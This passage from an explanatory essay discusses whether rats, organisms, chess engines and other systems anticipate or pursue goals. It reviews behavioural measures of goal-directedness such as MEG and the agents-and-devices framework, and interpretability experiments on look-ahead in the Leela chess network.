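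This is good evidence that the rat's brain contains a model of the arena and that the model can represent a path before the rat takes it. It doesn't establish that the rat chooses its path *because* of the sequence. Jadhav and colleagues found in 2012 that interrupting the bursts of activity in which such sequences occur made rats worse at a maze task that relied on memory. But the interruption removed the bursts regardless of which path they represented, so it could have harmed memory instead of planning.

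Later results have weakened the case for the planning interpretation. Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, used a maze in which the rewarded arm changed periodically. The sequences did not reliably match the arm that the rat chose next. They more often represented places where the rat had found reward earlier or that it had not visited recently, which would make sense if the sequences serve to maintain memories.

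Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for about three seconds after a rat stopped, replay sequences avoided the path it had just taken. Replay of past paths became more common later in the pause. Their model attributes the avoidance to fatigue, which makes recently active cells temporarily harder to activate. A sequence may therefore point forwards partly because the cells for the path behind the rat are fatigued. This possibility makes a sequence's direction alone weaker evidence of a plan, though the rat could still use the sequence.

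The evidence from human movement bears more directly on whether a prediction is used. According to the standard account of reaching for an object, which Liu describes, signals from the eyes and arm arrive too late to guide a fast movement. The motor system therefore predicts the hand's position from the commands it has just sent and uses that prediction to correct the movement. Use is easier to establish in a chess engine than in either animal case because, as the minimax example showed, changing one stored score can change the move.

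### Must an anticipating system be alive?

Nadin (2014), in *Can Predictive Computation Reach the Level of Anticipatory Computing?*, treats anticipation as a defining characteristic of life. In his introduction to the second edition of Robert Rosen's book, he denies that machines running algorithms can anticipate. *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory* credits Rosen with discovering that all living organisms are anticipatory, which leaves open whether anything else is. Rosen came closer to Nadin's view in a 1985 essay that Nadin quotes. He wrote that complex systems allow for anticipation but simple ones do not, and he counted mechanisms as simple.

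Nadin compares a falling cat with a falling stone. A formula predicts that a stone dropped from 10 metres will land after about 1.43 seconds. A cat twists in the air to land on its feet, and how it falls also depends on whether it is tired, annoyed or experienced. Nadin concludes that the stone only reacts, while the cat also acts in anticipation of what might happen to it.

The comparison distinguishes cats from stones, but a chess engine isn't much like a stone either. Nadin himself describes a patent for a phone that detects when it is falling, compares its motion with stored data, and spins a small motor so that it lands on its back instead of its screen. If the phone calculates how it would land and corrects for that, it meets the working definition. Nadin replies that the phone doesn't care whether anyone is watching. That is surely true, but it concerns the phone's feelings rather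 than whether it acts on a prediction.

He also argues that machines need unambiguous representations, while living things can cope with ambiguity. This fits chess, where every piece is on a definite square, but it fits weather forecasting less well, because the measurements are incomplete and forecasters run their models many times to represent what they don't know. Even if a chess engine can handle only unambiguous positions, that limits what it can anticipate but doesn't show that it anticipates nothing.

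Soto-Astorga and Letelier exclude current AI for a different reason. They call large language models and deep reinforcement learning reactive because these systems calculate each new state from past states, using parameters that are fixed or adjusted by training. But a cell's next state also depends on its present state and surroundings, and the substitution in Chrisley's equation shows that this is true of any anticipatory system that obeys ordinary causation. Whether a system anticipates depends on whether a prediction is among the steps that produce its next state, as it is in a chess engine that searches.

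They add that these systems contain only statistical summaries of their training data, not a model that works out future states before they occur. We can check whether that is true of a particular network by inspecting it, and researchers have looked for look-ahead inside Leela, a chess network. The claim is false for a program that explicitly searches. If we encode a position and have the program calculate a legal move, we get the same result as if we had made the move on the board and encoded the new position. The program can do this several moves deep before anyone moves a piece.

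In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, Rovatsos accepts that game programs anticipate. His example is AlphaGo, which learned from 30 million positions in human Go games and then played against itself. When playing, it chooses a move by estimating the positions likely to follow. Rovatsos distinguishes these estimates from what its designers anticipated, which was roughly how well the finished program would play. The designers did not work out the individual replies in advance, so the predictions that determined its moves were not theirs.

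Rovatsos also points out that a search program can consider only the possibilities its designers allowed for. A route planner may find the shortest road from Edinburgh to London without considering that the car could run out of petrol. Similarly, a chess engine may foresee a mate without foreseeing that its opponent could knock over the board. People's predictions are also limited, but less narrowly.

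The engine differs from an organism in one of the ways Soto-Astorga and Letelier emphasise. A bacterium will die if its predictions fail badly enough, whereas losing leaves an engine in the same condition as winning. They think a system can make a genuine mistake only by a standard of its own, and that an organism gets such a standard from its need to keep itself alive. This is a good reason to say that organisms, unlike engines, have a stake in their predictions.

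The fact that an engine's predictions don't help preserve it is a poor reason to deny that it anticipates, because people often anticipate things that have no bearing on their survival. Someone playing a friendly game may see a mate coming and move her king, though missing it would not have affected her health. Requiring every prediction to help preserve the system would exclude her along with the engine. One could require only that the system be the kind of thing that preserves itself, but this would make Nadin's claim nearly true by definition and would not help explain how either player chose a move.

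The table applies the four conditions to the main examples. The first three together amount to the working definition.

| System | Contains a model | Model gets ahead | Acts on the prediction | Preserves itself by doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Fielder using only the ball's apparent rise | No | No | No | No |
| Second laser | Arguably is one | Yes | No | No |
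| Weather model alone | Yes | Yes | No, apart from starting its next run | No |
| Weather model connected to a flood barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it protects a city |
| Cell with forward activation | A very simple one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rat returning to its home well | Yes | Yes | Probably, but evidence from the sequences is mixed | Yes, by finding food |
| Chess engine that searches | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
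| Person avoiding mate in a friendly game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

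## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour, 2018–2026

To tell whether a system anticipates, observers have to look inside it for a prediction. Goals seem easier to study from outside, because observers who take the intentional stance ascribe them from behaviour alone. But Dennett left observers to judge when ascribing a goal helps them predict behaviour well enough to take the goal seriously, so disagreements about thermostats and torpedoes can persist. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation.

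### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description specifies how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description specifies the system's goal, and we work out from that goal what the system would do.

A device description suits a falling stone, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. An agent description suits the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves without any search, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical account, which is mostly a huge list of numbers.

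If neither kind of description starts as the favourite, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose the agent descriptions together gave the observed behaviour a probability of 1 in 100, and the device descriptions gave it 1 in 400. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the square in front of them and the direction of their last move. That makes 24 possible situations and, with four moves available in each, about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible sets of rules. Each agent's goal is one of the balloons, and it usually takes a shortest route there but sometimes makes mistakes.

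The table shows how well each kind of description predicted some of the paths. Each score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the description gave to the whole path. Lower scores are better, and a score one unit lower means that the description gave the path about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
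| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight run, the difference of nearly 7 units means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent description also predicts the long route to the blue balloon better, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. That balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route. When the triangle changed its target, the agent description won only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without switching, it scored 92.1, which was worse than the device description.

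The results depend on which descriptions the researchers put on each list. In another run the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device description won easily. The list of goals contained only the four balloons, so it left out the goal of avoiding walls, which one might attribute to this triangle. The method also compares only the device and goal descriptions, even when both predict poorly. For the random path, giving each direction a one-in-four chance at every step would have produced a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of either description. The method still gives a probability of 92% that the triangle is a device.

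For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues suggest considering every description that a computer could run, and halving its starting probability for each extra bit of length. But "take this goal and work out the best action" is itself a program, so a device description never has to be much longer than an agent description. They therefore suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on the observer's computing power. They accept this and call their definition of agency relative. Nozick's Martians, who can calculate anything, might gain little from agent descriptions.

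### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between two labels with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. In the paper's main example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right. The score measures how well we can predict the mouse's move by assuming that it wants the cheese.

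Knowing the goal isn't enough for a prediction, because a mouse can want cheese and be bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the mouse could have. For each level, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, the prediction takes the form

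*p*<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(β *u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(β *u*(*d*′, *s*)).

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it does, and the sum runs over all its options. The number *u*(*d*, *s*) is the *expected utility* of *d*, meaning how good its results would be on average by the standard of the proposed goal. The number β indicates how strongly the system favours better options. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. For a system that chooses among *n* options, the score is

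MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ln *p*<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*)] − ln(1/*n*),

where E means the average over what the system actually does. The last term subtracts the accuracy of a random guess. For a series of decisions, one adds up these differences, and the utility of each option has to include what may follow from it later.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and we count getting the cheese as +1 and missing it as −1.

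1. If β is ln 2, the formula gives going to the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. This matches the mouse, and no other value of β predicts it better.
2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50.
3. A random guess between two options gives ln ½, or −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign in front of scores that come from a negative β.

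The measure uses the best β for each goal so that the units of the payoffs don't matter. If β were always 1, the average logarithm for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 with payoffs of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with payoffs of +2 and −2. Doubling the payoffs would make the mouse seem more goal-directed, although it would want the same thing.

### Chess moves and tomorrow's rain

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on a small grid. The following figures for a chess engine and a weather model follow from the same formula but are not their results.

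Suppose a chess engine always plays whichever of its 30 legal moves gives it the best chance of winning, and there is only one such move. With a large enough β, the formula predicts that move with near certainty, so the engine scores 0 − ln(1/30) = ln 30, or about 3.4. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random, and a choice among 30 options can provide more evidence than a choice between two. The engine's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it is five times as keen to win as the perfect mouse is to eat. If five of the 30 moves tie for the best chance of winning, the goal doesn't determine which of them the engine will play, and the score falls to ln(30/5), or about 1.8.

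In another of their experiments, which shows a similar effect, a simulated agent crosses a grid to a goal while a wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. The score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 16.8 when it was three squares wide, because more ways of behaving do well at an easy task. The agent still headed for the nearest goal squares. When the researchers used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the average score stayed between 32 and 36 for all goal widths.

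Now suppose a weather model forecasts either rain or a dry day. For the goal of making it rain tomorrow, its score is zero. The forecast can't change the weather, so the chance of rain is the same whichever forecast the model gives, and *u* is the same for both. Whatever β we choose, the formula gives each forecast a probability of one half, which is no better than a random guess. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any goal that a system's decisions cannot affect.

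The model's output does affect the accuracy of its forecast. Suppose the day's measurements always make one of two kinds of weather 80% likely, and the model always forecasts that kind. It will be wrong one day in five, but its forecast is always the better of the two options, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69, for accuracy, the same as the perfect mouse scores for getting cheese.

The score of zero is appropriate, since the model does nothing to cause rain. The high score for accuracy is harder to interpret. People chose the model's equations, or trained it on past weather, to make its forecasts accurate, and MEG can't show whether the model itself pursues accuracy or only its makers did.

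### The quickest path to a stone

A ray of light raises a similar problem, though it has no makers. Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above the surface of a pond, and a stone lies 3 metres below the surface and 4 metres to one side. A straight line from the lamp to the stone would cross the surface 2 metres along, but the light that reaches the stone crosses about 2.4 metres along. Light travels about a quarter slower in water than in air, so this bent path is the quickest one between the two points.

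We can predict the light's path exactly by assuming that it wants to reach the stone as soon as possible. MEG doesn't give us grounds to reject this assumption. If we divide the 4 metres of surface into 40 strips and treat the strip that the light crosses as its decision, the light scores ln 40, or about 3.7, for arriving quickly, which is higher than the chess engine's 3.4. (The calculation for the light isn't from MacDermott and colleagues either.)

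Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test in 2022. In MacDermott and colleagues' description, an agent is a system that adapts to changes in how its environment works. The test is whether the system would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects.

If someone lowers a thick slab of glass into the pond above the stone, the quickest path from the lamp to the stone crosses the surface at a different point, because light is slower in glass than in water. But the ray that used to hit the stone still enters the water at the same point, bends there by the same amount, and now misses the stone. The lamp sends out light in all directions, and the principle of least time describes whichever ray reaches the stone. A lifeguard running to a swimmer also covers extra distance on the sand, where she is faster. But if she sees a bank of weed on her usual route, she enters the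 water somewhere else. She changes her route because of what she would meet along it, whereas each ray responds only to the material it has reached.

A simple thermostat does badly on this test too. If someone connects it to an air conditioner, it will go on cooling a room that is already too cold. A searching chess program does better, because it chooses different moves if a programmer changes the stalemate rule. A trained network that plays without searching is harder to classify. With its connections fixed, it might go on playing by the old rules, but its developers could retrain it under the new ones. According to Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Kenton and colleagues' definition takes into account how a system came to exist. On that basis the network might pass as a product of its training, and so might the weather model. This again raises the question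 of whose goal it is, because the developers decide what to train for.

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' test needs someone to label certain variables in advance as "mechanisms", which determine how other variables behave. One can draw the mouse and its cheese with or without such labels, and the test finds an agent only in the labelled version. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Dennett's view suggests that agency is a matter of degree. But MacDermott and colleagues admit that their own measure, MEG, considers only the situations that a system actually meets, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the grid. They suggest that calculating MEG under deliberately changed conditions might fix this.

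### A goal for everything

MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of target. Any system that always responds the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore see little point in measuring how far a language model aims to produce the text it produces.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how general this problem is. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs and wants to describe it as having beliefs and a goal. The theorist makes up an environment in which an event called "success" may or may not happen at each step. The description fits if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The made-up environment represents both what the system believes about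 its surroundings and what it wants. It need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

Every system fits at least one description of this kind. For example, in an environment where success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good, so a machine that prints random letters performs as well as possible.

One might try to exclude such trivial cases by requiring that every other behaviour do worse than the system's own. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system meets this requirement for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history.

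Random behaviour can't be the only best behaviour, because its chance of success is a weighted average of the chances of the actions it mixes. Suppose a machine goes left 30% of the time and right 70% of the time. If going left succeeds with probability 0.4 and going right with probability 0.6, the machine succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. It would do better by always going right. If left and right were equally good, always going right would do just as well as the mixture.

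A theorist can invent an environment that punishes a deterministic system for any departure from its actual behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo call the result of a departure "doom", meaning that success can never happen again. The system must also never be certain that it has already succeeded, because it could then do anything without reducing its chances. Even a stone that lies still can be described this way, as believing that it will lose all hope of success if it moves slightly. The example is similar to Dennett's lectern.

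The theorist's description already covers every possible input, so asking what would have happened with different inputs doesn't help here, though it did against Putnam's rock.

McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to attempts to identify agents by their behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues'. If every deterministic system ideally pursues some goal, ideal pursuit can't distinguish agents from other systems. But the goals in these proofs take very long to describe. To describe a chess engine this way, the theorist would have to list the move it makes in every situation, so the description would be no shorter than a device description. "It is trying to win" takes only a few words and can be used to predict moves that nobody has listed. By Dennett's test of compression, only the short description captures a real pattern. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their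 framework doesn't yet determine which descriptions are better, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation.

Such limits also affect the theorem. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off at each exit with probability *p*, he gets home with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. This reaches its maximum of ¼ only when *p* is ½, so the only optimal policy for a driver who can't remember is a random one.

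McGregor and colleagues also found that behaviour can mislead an observer about an agent's beliefs. Suppose a lost hiker calls for help on a radio that she thinks has a 90% chance of working, and she can't tell whether the call got through. If it did, help is on its way and what she does next makes no difference. If the radio is broken, she needs to light a fire. So she lights one, just as she would if she were certain that the radio was broken. An observer can describe her as certain of this without contradicting anything she does, although she thinks the radio probably works.

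### Beliefs that have to fit together

Biehl and Virgo assume that we know how a system's internal states change, and ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs, rather than how well a description predicts the system's behaviour. The POMDPs of their title are decision problems in which a system can't observe the full state of its surroundings and earns rewards for its actions. An interpretation assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden surroundings. It must meet two conditions. After each input, the new internal state must stand for the beliefs obtained by updating the old ones with Bayes's rule. The system must also take the best action, given those beliefs and the reward that the interpretation ascribes to it.

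They give the example of a machine whose only internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. They interpret the number as the machine's probability that something hidden is in condition A rather than condition B.

1. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine is supposedly certain of B. It outputs action 1.
2. In the ascribed problem, action 1 leads from B to A or B with equal probability.
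3. The machine then receives a signal that has a probability of 1/5 in condition A and 3/5 in condition B.
4. By Bayes's rule, the probability of A is now (½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5), or 0.25.
5. The machine's own update rule changes the number from 0 to 0.25.

The two results agree, as the interpretation requires at every step. If the machine's rule had changed the number to 0.6, the interpretation would have failed, no matter how sensible the machine's actions looked.

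This test can refute a particular claim about what an internal state stands for, which a study of outward behaviour can't do. But it doesn't exclude trivial interpretations. For any deterministic machine, we could imagine a hidden double that goes through the same states, and a reward for doing whatever the machine does. Under that interpretation, the machine would always have correct beliefs about its double and always take the best action.

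The test is also too strict to be a general definition of having goals. It requires perfect updating of beliefs and the best possible action, so it would exclude a goalkeeper who misjudges a shot, and probably any chess program that stops searching after a few moves. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision and that other notions of agency are possible. One advantage of their approach is that a system's beliefs about its surroundings can be wrong, as long as its beliefs and actions fit together.

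### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse:

- The grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other.
- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It can't move, so for the stone too, random and ideal behaviour are the same.
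- A black hole takes the place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the missing cheese that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But under MacDermott and colleagues' result about goals that a system can't affect, the mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in such a grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. That is true, but equal scores of zero mean only that nothing the mouse does in this grid is evidence that it wants cheese. The stone also scores zero under the same result, as Rajcic and Søgaard allow. It would score zero anyway, because it has only one option and ln 1 is zero.

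They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices arguably do affect where it goes. The result about influence, as MacDermott and colleagues state it, may then not apply, since it concerns goals that the decision has no causal path to. But the formula still gives zero, because if both directions end in the black hole, both have the same utility, and no value of β predicts the mouse's choice better than a coin toss. The score would be above zero only if we changed the goal, for example to reaching the hole as quickly as possible, and the mouse took the shorter way.

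A hungry mouse might search every corner of an empty grid because it wants cheese, like Scheffler's cat waiting at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. MEG misses this and gives a score of zero, because it depends on what the mouse's moves can achieve in the real grid. An experimenter could put some cheese back and measure again, or use an interpretation of Biehl and Virgo's kind to credit the mouse with a false belief that there is cheese to find. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, which first estimates what a system can do and then measures how far it uses that ability for a given task. This would help to distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't reach it.

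Their objection about how precisely to state a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want just to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can settle some of these questions. If the mouse ignores the cheese when there is bread nearby, it probably didn't want cheese in particular. But one can always add another detail to the goal that no experiment has tested.

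MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this objection, although they don't present it that way. If a system's decisions affect a distant goal only through some earlier state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the goal. They put this in terms of time, saying that a system directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow. A chess engine's move affects the result only through the positions that follow. If later play depends only on the position, the engine must score at least as high for reaching certain positions ten moves later as for winning. We can't tell from the score alone that winning is the end and the positions are the means.

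Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. In their example, two mice want the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. She has to work out whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the other mouse may be reasoning about her. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could still measure a chess engine's goal-directedness against a fixed opponent by treating the opponent as part of the environment, though the score might change with a different opponent.

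They conclude that such scores measure the relation between a system and the researchers' model of it, rather than a property of the system alone. The examples support a weaker claim, that a score is meaningless until someone has chosen the goal, the options and the environment. A train's speed also depends on what we choose to measure it against, but nobody thinks speed is subjective. Once we have made the choices for MEG, the mouse's behaviour determines whether it scores 0.19 or 0.69. The comparison with speed is imperfect, because a simple rule converts a speed measured from the platform into one measured from another train, but no such rule converts a score for winning into a score for capturing the queen.

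Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that so many different sets of connections can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. But they gave the program only the raw connection strengths. An investigator might learn more by giving a chess network a position and following what happens inside the network.

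## Look-ahead in chess networks and beliefs in language models, 2024–2026

A behavioural score can measure how reliably an engine plays winning moves, but not whether it considers any replies before it moves. With a program of Shannon's kind, we can find out by reading the code. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is harder to check because it contains a neural network that picks strong moves without searching. The network takes in a position, performs a fixed series of arithmetical steps, and outputs a probability for each legal move. Nobody wrote a step that considers the opponent's reply, so if the network looks ahead, it learned to do so in training. Finding out whether it does takes experiments.

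### How a search trains a network that doesn't search

In play, Leela normally combines the network with a programmed search, and the network learns from the results of searches. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes an early version of the training cycle. It starts with the rules of chess and a network whose connections have random strengths, so the first games consist largely of random moves. These games still end in wins, losses and draws, which is enough for training to begin. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain how the search comes in:

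1. The engine plays against itself. Before each move it searches, using two outputs of the network. The *policy* output gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* output estimates how the game will end from a given position.
2. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good values. The engine plays the move with the most visits.
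3. Training adjusts the connections so that the policy comes closer to each move's share of the visits, and the value comes closer to the actual result of the game.
4. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games. In one run in 2018, a batch was 32,000 games.

Suppose the search makes 800 visits, of which 600 go to a knight move, 160 to a rook move and 40 to a pawn move. The policy's target for that position is 75%, 20% and 5%. Before training, the network might have given the knight move only 10%, and it took hundreds of visits to reveal how good the move was. After training, the network should favour such moves immediately.

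The targets therefore contain the results of looking ahead, but training doesn't determine how the network reproduces them. Block's conversation machine stores every reply in advance, but the network has only about 109 million adjustable numbers, far too few to store an answer for every position. It might have learned many rules of thumb, such as that a knight attacking two valuable pieces is usually well placed. Or it might have learned to work out, within a single pass, what would happen after a move.

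The network's design makes it possible to test this. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The lists pass through 15 layers. In each layer, 24 *attention heads* carry information between squares, and then another step processes each square by itself. At the end, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of design added over 100 rating points to Leela's strength, and that versions of the engine using it beat Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, in major tournaments. Those versions also used search, which the experiments described here removed to study the network alone.

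### A rook move that nobody has made yet

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. The network by itself reaches a rating above 2,600 on the site. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

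The researchers discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent a winning line it had missed. About 22,500 remained. This was a sensible way to test for look-ahead, but we can't infer from the results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The results were weaker for the other 17%.

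The main technique was *activation patching*. For the knight sacrifice it works like this:

1. Change one detail of the position, in this case on h6, so that the network prefers a different move. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that had little effect on the weaker network.
2. Run the network on the changed position and record its numbers.
3. Run it on the original position, but at one layer overwrite the list for one square with the list recorded in step 2.
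4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

A large fall means the list for that square carried information the network needed. In the early layers, overwriting h6 caused the largest fall, as expected, since the two positions differ there. In the middle layers it was h4, even though nothing happens there until the third move. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. The same pattern held on average across the puzzles.

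Jenner and colleagues measured each fall in *log odds*, defined as ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] for a move with probability *p*. The table also includes two experiments in which they cut links between squares instead of overwriting a list.

| Change inside the network | Fall in the log odds of the right move | A move at 50% would drop to |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the third move's destination in layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
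| Overwriting whichever unrelated square mattered most in layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| Cutting one link in one attention head | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Less than 18% |
| Cutting the links out of the third move's destination, in heads for the piece that goes there | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

Patching alone shows that the network relies on information stored on h4, but not that this information is about a rook arriving there. It might be about the present position, such as the fact that Black doesn't defend h4. The experiments on links help to distinguish between these possibilities.

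The single link in the third row belongs to a head called L12H12, which often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", though it only moves between two squares on the current board. Each head has 4,096 possible links, out of about 1.5 million in the network, and cutting this one did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 together. But the large effects occurred in a minority of puzzles, so this head can't be the only route.

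Other heads have links that resemble the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network is computing what a rook could do from h4, it might use the rook heads to find the squares the rook could reach. The researchers tested this on puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move. Cutting the links for the piece that would arrive on the square seriously impaired the network, while cutting the corresponding links for other pieces had little effect.

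This is the hardest result to explain by rules of thumb about the present position, because the piece hasn't arrived yet. Even a network that followed a rule such as "prefer the knight move if a rook could reach h4 and would be strong there" would be using a consequence of a future move to choose the present one.

The last experiment used a *probe*, a small program trained to read information from the network's numbers. Given the first move's destination, the probe identified the destination of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random connections reached only 15%, so the accuracy did not come from the probe alone. A probe can still find information that a network never uses, which is why the patching matters. The move is also easier to predict here than it would be in ordinary play, because every puzzle has one clear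 winning line and the network had solved them all.

By the working definition, this is good evidence of anticipation. The interventions in Leela are less precise than those possible in Shannon's program, where someone can change the stored score of a reply and nothing else. Overwriting Leela's list for h4 replaces everything the network has recorded about that square. This is still more specific than the rat experiment that interrupted bursts of hippocampal activity regardless of which path they represented. Jenner and colleagues say they don't know the exact procedure the network follows, and that they looked for look-ahead along one line of play without testing whether the network compares several lines.

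### Seven moves and two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both how far ahead the network looks and how it compares lines. Cruz used about 2,200 longer puzzles to look for traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting the opponent's turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The probe became less accurate the further ahead the move was. Its accuracy was low for the seventh move, though better than with a random network, and Cruz thinks this is near the limit of what the network can do.

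To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz found 609 positions where two continuations were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of around one half. Overwriting the square where one line's third move would land often made the network more likely to start the other line. Similarly, lowering the value of one line makes a minimax program more likely to choose another. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single solution, but they suggest that the network weighs alternatives by what happens later in each.

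In other ways the network is quite unlike minimax, which applies the same procedure to every line. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head mattered much. The fifth move had a strong effect when it followed a capture of this kind, and hardly any when it recaptured on the square where the opponent had just moved. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in other lines.

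The same sequence of captures seems to activate L12H12 whether it begins on the first move or the third. The network may have a general method that it applies at different depths, or it may have learned to recognise a common pattern wherever it occurs. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction matters less than it may seem for anticipation in the sense used here, because the definition requires a prediction that affects the action and allows the system to be much better at predicting some kinds of event than others. Human players also find some combinations much easier to see than others.

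### The mate that the last layer drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek tested what the network would play if it stopped early by switching off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and reading the move probabilities from what was left. In their tournament, the network played at a rating of about 990 when stopped after the sixth layer, 1,670 when stopped after the second-to-last layer, and 2,268 when run in full.

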